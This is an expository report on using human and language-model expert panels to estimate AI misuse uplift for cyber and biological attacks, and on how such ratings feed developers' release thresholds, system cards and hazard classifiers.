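Reporting the spread of experts' scores keeps the most information but leaves the decision to somebody else. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), by Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University, discusses when it makes sense to combine experts' judgements. If experts have different theories of how something works, an average may describe a view that none of them holds. The analyst can instead work through the decision separately with each expert's score. This shows whether the decision depends on the choice of expert, which an average would hide. If the developer would restrict a document whichever expert's score it used, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

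A further round is most useful when people have misread the question or missed some evidence. In the pandemic-policy study, the reviewers' agreed rating equalled the lowest of their separate ratings in 21 of 27 cases and was one point higher in the other six. The study presents this as strong evidence that discussion finds problems that single reviewers miss. That may be right, but a group that always gave in to its harshest member would produce a similar pattern. Either way, taking the lowest rating without any discussion would have given almost the same results.

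Experts can also look for the questions that divide them, though this takes longer. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause a catastrophe for humanity this century. The worried group put the chance at about 20% and the sceptics at about 0.12%. Together, they looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other, and they expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap.

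*Why They Disagree* (2025) concludes that such disputes are mainly about causes and predictions, not morals. So even a factual dispute can last through months of discussion if it concerns events decades away. This approach is more promising for uplift, because a trial can answer some questions within a year. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scientists who had worked with their opponents in this way, about 34% said somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Even if the experts still disagree, the developer learns which evidence would be worth paying for.

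Organisations often require consensus when they build tests, as BioTIER did for all its prompts. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who develop safety benchmarks. Some saw low agreement as a fault to overcome, and others as a sign that safety is partly a matter of opinion. Li and colleagues also cite a review of 210 safety benchmarks, 94% of which disclosed uncertainty about their labels. The developers often responded by leaving out borderline items. A model can do well on such a test and still handle borderline requests badly. A developer deciding about a real document can't leave it out, so the effect of requiring consensus depends on which choice needs it. The six votes on the US board against publishing Fouchier's paper would have blocked it if publication had required unanimity, but the paper would have gone through if withholding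 it had required unanimity.

The outlier rule in the B3 pilot trims scores, and a majority vote can have much the same effect. Saebo and colleagues used the majority's score, or the rounded average if all three scores differed. Scores of 1, 1 and 4 therefore give 1, and scores of 1, 2 and 4 give 2, which is still on the safe side of the line. These rules protect the developer from careless raters, but they also prevent a lone expert from ever moving a task across the line when the other two think it safe.

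The case for following the most cautious experts rests on the size of the possible harm. Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Suppose that wrongly releasing a document would do 1,000 times as much harm as wrongly withholding it. It is then better to withhold the document if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds about one in 1,000, so a single worried expert with a 5% chance of being right is enough to justify withholding it.

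*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* examines groups in which any one member can act alone, as when several developers hold the same information. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous document harmless and releasing it, the chance that at least one does so is 41%. The most permissive developer determines the outcome for everyone, so each developer has reason to be more cautious than its own panel's average suggests.

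A rule of acting on the highest score becomes stricter as the panel grows. If each expert has an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm over a harmless document, a panel of five will block it 23% of the time and a panel of 20 will block it 64% of the time. A developer that adds experts to improve its ratings would therefore remove much more harmless material. The rule also gives the most influence to the most pessimistic expert, and the forecasts of unrelated catastrophes suggest that such people may be pessimistic in general.

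It isn't always clear which choice is more cautious. The minority on the US board feared that publication would help an attacker, while the majority feared that secrecy would leave countries less prepared for a natural pandemic, and either outcome could have cost many lives.

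## Can language models stand in for an expert panel?

Every method described so far needs qualified people with time to spare, and there are few of them. When SaferAI wanted estimates of how AI would change the risk from ransomware, it approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, report that each expert had to make 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then review them in a second round. That covered one of nine attack scenarios, and the full set needed thousands of estimates. A developer that filters training data may have millions of documents to judge. At five minutes each, a million documents would take one expert about 42 working years.

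Language models can produce thousands of estimates quickly and cheaply, so researchers have started to use them as simulated experts.

### Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replace everyone in a Delphi exercise with a language model, including the mediator who summarises the answers. The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers write a persona for each of five panelists, meaning a description of a background and a way of thinking that the model should adopt. One is a defensive security specialist with ten years' experience, and another is a compliance officer.
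2. Each panelist receives the same question and evidence, and gives an estimate with written reasons, without seeing the other answers.
3. The mediator summarises the spread of estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower numbers. It doesn't identify the panelists or recommend a number.
4. Each panelist reads the summary and then revises or confirms the estimate.
5. The researchers average the final estimates.

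Lorenz and Fritz also calculate a 95% interval from the differences between panelists. The interval shows how much the panelists disagree, not how likely the average is to be right.

A Delphi study with people usually takes three to four months. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware exercise with simulated panels, each run took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 or $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. They can also change one piece of evidence and rerun the whole panel, whereas people would tire or be influenced by remembering their earlier answers. They had GPT-5.1 repeat an expert study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. After they added observations made since the original study, the panel's median estimates fell by about 20%.

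### Tests against known answers

Nobody knows the true answers to the questions such panels are meant for, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on benchmark results that were already public. They took tables of various AI agents' results on three sets of computer security tasks, hid one result at a time and had the panel estimate it from the rest. The hidden results in effect served as seed questions. The table gives the correlation between the estimates and the true results in the February 2026 version of the paper. A correlation of 1 would mean that estimates and results rose and fell exactly together.

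| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 | Either model, with names and descriptions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.92 | 0.94 | About 0.82 |
| Cybench | 0.87 | 0.95 | Near zero or negative |
| CyberGym | Above 0.94 | Above 0.94 | About 0.5 to 0.7 |

The last column shows that the panels used the information they received, especially the descriptions of the agents. On BountyBench, however, they could get most of their accuracy from the other numbers in the table, since predicting the average for each type of task gives a correlation of 0.79.

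On Cybench and CyberGym, achieving a higher correlation than the comparison rule is not evidence of predictive skill. The rule predicts each agent's result by averaging all the other agents' results. Its predictions always have a correlation of -1 with the actual results, because leaving out a high result lowers the average of the rest and leaving out a low one raises it.

Lorenz and Fritz call this a test of calibration, but a high correlation doesn't establish calibration in the usual sense. A panel whose estimates were always 20 points too high would still have a perfect correlation. A revised version of the paper answers this concern for Cybench, where the typical error was only 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 4.9 for Opus 4.1. It also tests whether the models were remembering published results. When the models weren't given the other agents' results and descriptions, their errors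 rose to 18.9 and 13.4 points, so memory can't explain most of the accuracy.

These results are good, but estimating an AI agent's score from the scores of similar agents is easier than what a developer needs to do, which is estimate how much a document or a model would help a person. Hanea and Nane's warning that skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another also applies to simulated experts.

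### Comparisons with human experts

For questions closer to uplift, models' estimates can only be compared with people's. In an earlier SaferAI study, two panels of human experts estimated an attacker's chance of success at one stage of a cyberattack, given AI models of increasing ability. The chance without AI was 25%. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average. Lorenz and Fritz stress that GPT-5.1's panel was closer than this to the first human panel, Panel A, differing by only 5.0 points.

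This standard is easy to meet because the human panels are so far apart. Answers halfway between the two would be 8.3 points from each. GPT-5.1 was closer than that to Panel A, but it must have been at least 11.6 points from Panel B. Opus 4.1 generally gave higher estimates than either human panel and was 12.8 points from Panel A. On one task, the two models' panels gave estimates of 51% to 61%, while the human panels gave estimates of 30% to 39%.

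SaferAI ran a simulated panel alongside the nine human experts in the ransomware study, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five personas. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, and the increase in total risk implied by the human experts' estimates could be more than ten times the increase implied by the simulated experts' estimates.

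Murray and colleagues also found that the model's estimates of uplift sometimes fell as the tasks got harder. This was illogical, because they had told the model that the imagined AI could do every task up to the given difficulty. Human experts made mistakes too. One apparently ignored the baseline and gave an estimate three times lower.

The repeat by Lorenz and Fritz shows how much the estimates depend on the choice of model. The table gives the median final estimates for an AI able to do the hardest task.

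| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

In SaferAI's exercise, Sonnet 4.5 gave lower quantities than people, while Opus 4.1, from the same company, gave far higher ones. A developer therefore can't correct simulated experts' answers by raising or lowering them all by a fixed amount. The written reasons don't help much either, because both panels named the same limits on the number of attackers, such as law enforcement, but gave numbers that differed by a factor of 6.5.

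On one question in the repeat, a simulated panel also gave in to its majority. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and those who pay give $550,000 on average. The question was meant to be about the average among those who pay, but its wording suggested the average across all successful attacks, which would be $165,000. Four of the five panelists from each model started from the lower figure, while the human experts used the higher one.

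The mediator then reported that one panelist was well above the rest. The Opus panelist who had read the question as intended cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, saying it had been an outlier. The new figure fits neither reading of the question. The corresponding GPT-5.1 panelist kept its estimate and correctly suggested that the others were answering a different question. When Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, all ten panelists gave first estimates within 6% of $550,000. So simulated experts have the same trouble with vague questions as the respondents to Lugar's survey, and a second round can make it worse.

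### Forecasting and judging research

Evidence from outside these panels is mixed, but AI systems have become very good at forecasting events whose outcomes are soon known. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that on August 20, 2026, a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville, who has been working with an AI forecasting company, had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* uses a separate test and also finds that AI has probably caught up with superforecasters.

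*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is not a statistically significant lead (p = 0.935). A year earlier they had led by about 20 points. The four best individual forecasters were still people. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so adding more simulated experts doesn't necessarily improve a panel.

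Models have done much worse at judging research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which proposal in each of 92 pairs an experienced researcher had preferred. The proposals were for AI safety research. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time. The other leading models scored as low as about 41%, and none did clearly better than guessing.

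The human figure of 77% applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected for clear preferences. The ten researchers who rated the original proposals agreed with one another only 53% of the time before any discussion. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that researchers had discussed with a colleague and then held with strong confidence. The team also required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. So on typical proposals, people may be little better than models at predicting what another expert would prefer.

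Some of the models' errors were unrelated to the quality of the proposals. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although their instructions included the researchers' guidance not to focus on this.

Rating how much a document would help an attacker is more like judging proposals than forecasting. Forecasters and the people who build forecasting bots learn within months whether they were right, but ratings of a proposal that was never tried or a document that no attacker used can usually be compared only with other opinions. TASTE does not test ratings of danger, and models might do better at those. The forecasting results are a reason to expect useful answers to questions about something measurable, such as how many novices will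 finish a laboratory task.

### Shared errors, copied errors and conflicts of interest

Averaging helps when experts make different mistakes, but panelists drawn from one model may make the same ones. Suppose five mechanics estimate how long a repair will take, and each is typically wrong by ten minutes. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates is typically wrong by 4.5 minutes. If the correlation between any two mechanics' errors is 0.8, the average is typically wrong by 9.2 minutes, and adding more mechanics with equally correlated errors would never bring that below 8.9.

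The usual remedy is to give each simulated expert a persona. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes SaferAI's approach, uses detailed backgrounds and characters to encourage the variety found among real experts, but a language model wrote those profiles too. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced their five specialists with five copies of a single superforecaster persona, the panel's average estimates changed by only 3.0 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1.

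Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the Delphi structure matters more than the personas. Their result is equally consistent with the personas adding little real variety. SaferAI found that a second round did not significantly improve its simulated estimates. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated experts' closer agreement could reflect either genuine consensus or a lack of diversity. Using models from several companies should help with differences like the one over the number of attackers, but it would not have prevented the misreading of the ransom question, because most panelists from both companies made that mistake.

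A second worry is that a simulated panel can match human experts by repeating their mistakes. A panel that reproduced the human forecasts for the laboratory trial of novices would have been just as wrong. Lorenz and Fritz reply that agreement with people is only supporting evidence, and that a panel must first pass the tests with known answers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that when two methods agree, both may be wrong. SaferAI therefore hopes to publish predictions before uplift studies report their results, which would test simulated and human experts against the same results.

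The third worry is specific to ratings of knowledge. Recognising a useful piece of information takes knowledge of the subject, and a model with that knowledge may be able to supply the information itself. It might then rate as obvious something a beginner would struggle to find, much as the virologists may have done with laboratory skills. It might also misjudge how helpful models like itself are. Lorenz and Fritz point out that GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 gave similar estimates of the benchmark results, which suggests that neither was simply biased towards its own company's agents. This is less reassuring for uplift, where the two models' estimates were much further apart.

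SaferAI had a cybersecurity expert check all its simulated estimates of uplift for implausible values, but this safeguard also depends on scarce expert time. Lorenz and Fritz would keep human experts for the most important quantities and use models to estimate the rest. They also want tests in other fields, including biosecurity, before anyone relies on simulated panels there.

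## How do expert ratings enter the evaluation of a model?

Suppose experts estimate that a model doubles a beginner's chances of success. Before the developer can decide whether to release it, somebody has to work out how much harm the extra successes would cause and decide how much is too much. Some researchers do this with an explicit calculation, while Anthropic and OpenAI compare ratings and other test results with thresholds written in words.

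### From separate estimates to a range of harm

SaferAI, which ran the ransomware study, sets out its calculation in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a kind of attack.
2. Split each scenario into quantities that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate each quantity without AI, as a baseline.
4. Choose a test, usually a benchmark, that shows how capable a model is.
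5. Ask experts, using the IDEA protocol, what each quantity would be if attackers had a model at each of about five levels of capability.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation into a range for the total harm.

For deliberate misuse, the calculation is

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The same calculation applies to floods caused by home repairs of washing machines. Suppose 1,000 people each attempt 1.5 repairs a year, 10% of repairs cause a flood, and each flood costs $400. The yearly damage is $60,000. After a repair chatbot is released, 1,500 people each attempt two repairs a year, and only 8% of repairs cause a flood. The yearly damage still rises by 60%, to $96,000, because more people attempt repairs and each person attempts more of them. An expert who rated only the quality of the chatbot's advice would miss this increase.

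In step 5, experts see benchmark tasks in order of difficulty. They estimate each quantity assuming that a particular task is the hardest one the model can do reliably, meaning more than nine times in ten. When a new model appears, the developer can test it, find its hardest task and look up the experts' estimate without calling the panel together again. But it is hard for experts to infer from a security puzzle how a criminal group would fare with the same model. For example, neither benchmark in the cyber study tested the ability to deceive people, so Murray and colleagues had to assume that other skills gave some indication of it.

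Splitting a scenario into more steps makes each step easier to estimate. However, a fixed list of steps leaves out routes that an expert might have considered when judging the attack as a whole, and two experts may imagine quite different ways of completing the same step.

The simulation in step 6 picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many times. Using one expert per run keeps each person's answers together. Suppose one mechanic expects 2,000 repairs, 20% of them ending in floods, while another expects 500 repairs and 5%. They predict 400 and 25 floods, an average of about 213. If the simulation mixed their answers, the average would fall to about 156, and half the runs would pair one mechanic's number of repairs with the other's flood rate, a combination neither believes.

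Errors in the experts' own ranges carry through the simulation into the final range. Murray and colleagues reasoned that experts should be less certain, and so give wider ranges, when their estimates are far from the group's. The correlation between distance and width was 0.8 for one expert but only 0.08 for another, and averaged 0.38, so some of the experts were probably overconfident or underconfident.

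### What the cyber models found

Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Human experts estimated AI's effect for one of them, and simulated experts did so for the other eight. In seven of the nine, expected harm was higher with the AI models of October 2025 than without AI. It was generally higher still with a hypothetical model that could complete every task in the two benchmarks. None of the four quantities was the main cause of the increase in every case. The best models of October 2025 completed 55% of one benchmark and 12.5% of the other, so these results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

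In the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable attackers and ransomware against large companies, expected harm fell. The simulated experts had argued that AI tools might get in a skilled attacker's way. But part of the fall comes from the arithmetic. For quantities such as costs, the simulation uses a distribution with this average:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline for some cost runs from 10 to 150, with 20 as the most likely value and an average of 40. A simulated expert who thinks AI makes no difference might keep 20 as the most likely value but give a range of 10 to 30, which has an average of 20. The calculated cost then halves even though the expert expects no change. Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which they give as one reason for the fall.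 These two scenarios therefore don't show that AI makes such attacks less harmful.

The models also leave out any new defences that AI might prompt, an omission similar to the one the National Research Council criticised in the bioterrorism assessment. They handle rare but enormous losses poorly too, because experts estimate an average and their uncertainty about it, and few people can judge extreme cases by intuition. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. For now, the method is more useful for finding which estimates matter most and where experts disagree about them.

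### From test results to expected deaths

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, covers only epidemics started deliberately by one person or a very small group. It estimates how much more likely such an epidemic would become if AI reached a stated level of ability.

Two findings together would show that AI had reached that level. The first is a measurement from a randomised trial, showing that AI enables an additional 10% of science graduates to complete a demanding piece of laboratory work. The second is an expert rating of "satisfactory" for AI-assisted plans, from a panel similar to the one in RAND's red-team study. A calculation with six quantities then converts the number of people with the necessary ability into a number of deaths.

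Righetti based the estimates on past cases, comparisons with other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. The table compares Righetti's percentiles with the reviewers' median answer for each, assuming no new safeguards.

| Estimate | Whose | 5th percentile | 50th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of such an epidemic, baseline | Righetti | 0.02% | 0.15% | 1.4% |
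| | Reviewers | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Yearly chance once AI reaches the level | Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% | 13% |
| | Reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| Expected deaths a year, baseline | Righetti | 146 | 2,000 | 35,000 |
| | Reviewers | 100 | 2,000 | 68,000 |
| Expected deaths a year once AI reaches the level | Righetti | 1,200 | 14,000 | 305,000 |
| | Reviewers | 550 | 8,000 | 250,000 |

The two sets of estimates are fairly close, but this agreement is weaker support than it looks because the reviewers were responding to Righetti's analysis, which may have anchored them, and a median of eleven answers does not show the most divergent ones.

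Both sets of estimates imply that the risk would rise several times over. On Righetti's medians, the chance of an epidemic and the expected deaths each rise about sevenfold. On the reviewers' medians, the chance rises about sixfold and expected deaths about fourfold. These increases don't depend much on the width of the ranges, because the unknown number of people such an epidemic would kill appears in the calculation both before and after, and largely cancels out when one is divided by the other.

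The absolute amount of harm is much less certain. Righetti puts the increase at 12,000 expected deaths a year, values it at roughly $100 billion (about $8.3 million per death), and notes that this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The reviewers' medians imply an increase of 6,000 deaths, or about $50 billion, which is half of the $100 billion limit. Righetti's own range for deaths after AI reaches the level corresponds to between $10 billion and $2.5 trillion a year. Whether AI at this level would cross the limit therefore depends on whose median the developer uses, and on whether it uses a median or another value from the range.

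Righetti also concludes that a model at this level would probably need some targeted safeguards. The disagreement weakens that conclusion less, because even the reviewers' median estimate implies thousands of additional deaths a year.

The laboratory trial of novices suggests that AI had not reached the level by mid-2025, because a gain of 10 percentage points was outside the range compatible with its results. But it is not quite the trial Righetti's condition requires, because it tested different people on different tasks.

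### What developers publish

Developers usually report their decisions in a system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model meets the lower one, because it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It judges "with some uncertainty" that the model falls short of the higher one, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

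Expert ratings contribute to such judgements. According to *Section 2*, which summarises the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, at least 12 experts took part in red teaming, and their median uplift rating was 2 out of 4. They saw the model as a "force multiplier" that saved meaningful time but did not consistently produce new insights. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the higher threshold.

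A median of 2 isn't enough to answer that question. With 12 experts, five could have given the model a 4 without raising the median above 2. The threshold also isn't a point on the experts' scale, so Anthropic still has to decide what the ratings imply. For example, a model could save everyone a great deal of time without replacing anyone, or it could help most experts only a little but supply the one skill that a particular team lacked.

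The experts' findings nevertheless seem to matter a lot. In an outside review of the decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR finds that the decision depends mostly on red teaming by experts and non-experts, in which the model failed to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. The newest automated test MCNAIR knew of for the higher threshold dated from May 2026.

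Automated tests also become less useful as models improve, because a question that every model answers correctly cannot show which model is better. Ellison and colleagues at RAND found that many biology benchmark tasks are no longer informative. They used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates from right and wrong answers how hard each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. Models' recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk.

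SaferAI's method also has this problem. Once a model can do every task in a benchmark, the experts have no estimates for higher levels of capability, so a much stronger model released a year later would get the same risk estimate. SaferAI therefore selects benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum, but the panel has to make new estimates each time a benchmark is replaced. Until it does, the developer has to rely more on people's direct judgements of the model.

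Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Correcting a badly drawn threshold is sensible, but the change could reverse a decision even if every expert gave the same rating as before.

Crossing a threshold does not necessarily stop a release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announces the release of GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, with much stronger protections. OpenAI defines this level by what a model can do, such as carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The definition does not specify a number of attacks or an amount of damage.

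A developer can also offer different versions of a model to different users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. A developer that does this may respond to a higher uplift rating by tightening access instead of cancelling the release.

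Reflection, the company behind Beam, had less room to adjust because it released Beam with weights that anybody can download. If experts later raise their estimate of uplift, the company can't recall the copies. The evidence before such a release therefore matters more, but the uplift trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* had only 20 participants. Suppose a trial of that size compares success rates in two groups of ten. If two people in one group succeed, at least eight in the other would have to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A trial this small can detect a very large effect, but finding no significant difference is very weak evidence that a model is safe to release.

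### Two proposals for clearer thresholds

In July 2026, two groups proposed ways to make these decisions easier to compare. Gupta and colleagues want evaluators to fix the pass mark before collecting data, and they tried this on an unreleased model with 527 participants. Some participants wrote a plan without the model, some wrote one with it, and others wrote one without it and then revised it with the model.

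Two technical experts and two experts on how attackers operate graded each plan. If their scores differed by at least three points on an 11-point scale, or by at least 30 percentage points on a probability, another expert graded the plan too. This is gentler than the outlier rule in the B3 pilot, because it adds a score where that rule would throw one away. (The paper counts 67 experts in total, although its separate pools add up to 78. If the same 11 people graded the radiological and nuclear plans, that would explain the gap.)

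The model counts as giving "material uplift" if, on at least one measure, plans made with it score higher by a tenth of the scale or more and the difference is statistically significant. Both conditions must hold for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this test. The developer then gave the model further safety training and updated its content filter, which is one of the clearest published examples of ratings leading to a decision. When the developer repeated the evaluation, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

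The experts didn't know which plans involved the model, so a harsh grader would mark down both groups alike and leave the comparison fair. Gupta and colleagues' rule flags a model only if it helps people both to write new plans and to improve existing ones, which makes a false alarm from random variation less likely. But the rule could miss some real uplift. A model that greatly helped with new plans but not existing ones would pass as safe, although an attacker may need only one kind of help. Gupta and colleagues also report that the two effects went in opposite directions in at least one field, which suggests that a model could easily provide one without the other.

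Some of their additional criteria don't compare groups, so they are more exposed to errors in the experts' ratings. One compares the experts' average estimate of a plan's chance of success with the success rate of known past attempts. If the experts overestimate what beginners can do, as most forecasters of the laboratory trial did, plans will meet this criterion too easily. Another is met if experts judge the model's instruction to be at expert level for at least 10% of plans. All four fields met it, with shares from 19% to 69%. Gupta and colleagues chose the 10% threshold after discussions with experts, so the threshold is also an expert judgement.

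Anterola and colleagues instead look for a common minimum that would apply to every company. Companies use different baselines for cyberattacks, and they also differ in whether and how they define a threshold. Google DeepMind refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" without giving a figure, and Anthropic dropped its undecided cyber category in February 2026. Anterola and colleagues propose translating wording like Google DeepMind's into expected yearly harm, using much the same multiplication as SaferAI, and then multiplying the result by a factor for how widely the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the company's own service, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for downloadable weights. If a model would add $4 billion of harm a year with public access, a restricted release with a factor of 0.25 would add $1 billion.

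The result depends heavily on the baseline. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a model raised that harm by 1%, it would add $5 billion on the central estimate but only $1 billion at the low end. The same model would therefore exceed a company's $2 billion limit on the central estimate and fall within it at the low end. Most of the other inputs are the authors' own illustrative values, which they want to replace with elicited estimates, incident data and audits.

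Anterola and colleagues decline to propose a number for biology because they think the evidence is too thin. Righetti had similarly little evidence but published a number anyway, with a range of 0.15% to 13% a year. Anterola and colleagues need a minimum that an auditor could enforce, and a range that wide doesn't provide one. Righetti wanted to inform a decision that developers will have to make anyway, and a wide range is more useful for that than no range at all.

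### Can a number hide a guess?

A limit such as $100 billion a year rests partly on guesses about how many people would attempt an attack and how many of them would succeed. A reader who sees only the final figure can't tell which parts were measured and which were guessed. The estimates are also multiplied together, so if each of four is twice as high as it should be, the result is 16 times too high.

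Thresholds expressed in words also require guesses. Someone has to decide how much help counts as "meaningful", and OpenAI had to classify its ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence either way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* argues that numbers at least allow people to discover mistakes. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong than a prediction that it will rise tenfold. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise and the damage doesn't change, its makers have to review their estimates.

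The strength of this reply depends on what can be checked. Cyberattacks are frequent, and SaferAI expects that one predicted increase in a common type of ransomware attack would be large enough for security companies to notice. Even if they did, proving that AI caused it would be hard, because AI models and attackers' habits change at the same time.

Waiting for outcomes is almost useless for testing estimates of the risk of biological attacks. Suppose one developer accepts Righetti's baseline of 0.15% a year and another thinks the chance is already 1% a year. Ten years without an epidemic caused by such an attack would have a 98.5% chance under the first estimate and a 90% chance under the second. That outcome is only about 1.09 times as likely under the lower estimate, so it would be very weak evidence for it.

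Aviation has worked with very low probabilities for decades. SaferAI cites an American rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers can't confirm such a rate by watching one aircraft, but they can test its parts and calculate the overall rate from the results. Some parts of a biological risk estimate can be tested in the same way. A trial can measure how many graduates complete a piece of laboratory work, but not how many people would want to start an epidemic.

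Other experts can also check the numbers. SaferAI sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to review, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer, and an honest estimate that is moderately wrong may be harder to spot than a planted error.

When different panels give numbers, readers can also see where they conflict. For example, one panel expected the risk of an epidemic to rise fivefold once a model passed a virology test, but a later panel's estimate was no higher after a model had passed. Probably nobody would have noticed this conflict if both panels had answered in words.

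The reply is therefore convincing for the measurable parts of an estimate, but much weaker for the total. It also requires the developer to publish the parts. Righetti published the whole calculation as an online calculator, so a reader who thinks that far fewer people would attempt an attack can enter a lower number and see how the result changes. Readers cannot do this if they are given only a verdict or a median of 2 out of 4.

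## How do expert ratings decide what is filtered or refused?

The ratings in a system card concern a whole model. To filter training data or refuse requests, a developer needs a decision about every document or question, and there are far too many for experts to read. Experts therefore supply criteria, and software applies them. The process usually has five steps:

1. Experts describe what counts as hazardous.
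2. People or language models use the description to label examples.
3. The developer trains a classifier on the labelled examples.
4. The classifier scores every document or conversation.
5. The developer chooses a cut-off, then removes, refuses or reviews whatever scores above it.

An error at one step affects the later steps. Suppose a company wants to remove dangerous repair advice from a million pages about washing machines, 1,000 of which contain it. Its mechanics describe the hazard as any work with the back panel off. This description fits 900 of the dangerous pages but misses 100 about damaged plugs, and it also fits 2,000 harmless pages. A classifier then flags 95% of the pages that fit the description and 1% of those that don't.

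| Pages | Number | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, and fit the description | 900 | 855 |
| Dangerous, but don't fit it | 100 | 1 |
| Harmless, but fit it | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| Harmless, and don't fit it | 997,000 | 9,970 |

If the company tests the classifier against the mechanics' description, it will conclude that the classifier catches 95% of the dangerous pages. The classifier actually catches 85.6%, and about 93% of the pages it removes are harmless. More labelled examples would make it better at following the description but wouldn't help with the plugs, because every label repeats the mechanics' omission. A mistake in a single label matters less, since the classifier learns from thousands of others.

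### Criteria from a government agency

Anthropic's classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons is one of the clearest published examples of this process. The company built it with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported its launch that August. After a year of testing Claude models, NNSA staff gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that let it share the list with the company.

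Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated hundreds of artificial test prompts. NNSA then checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels. In a preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

Those figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts concerned weapons. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, so only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have a 45% chance of flagging none of those 80. In real use, it would wrongly flag 10,000 of every million harmless conversations.

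The classifier made mistakes when Anthropic tried it on a share of real conversations, flagging people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled these conversations as harmless.

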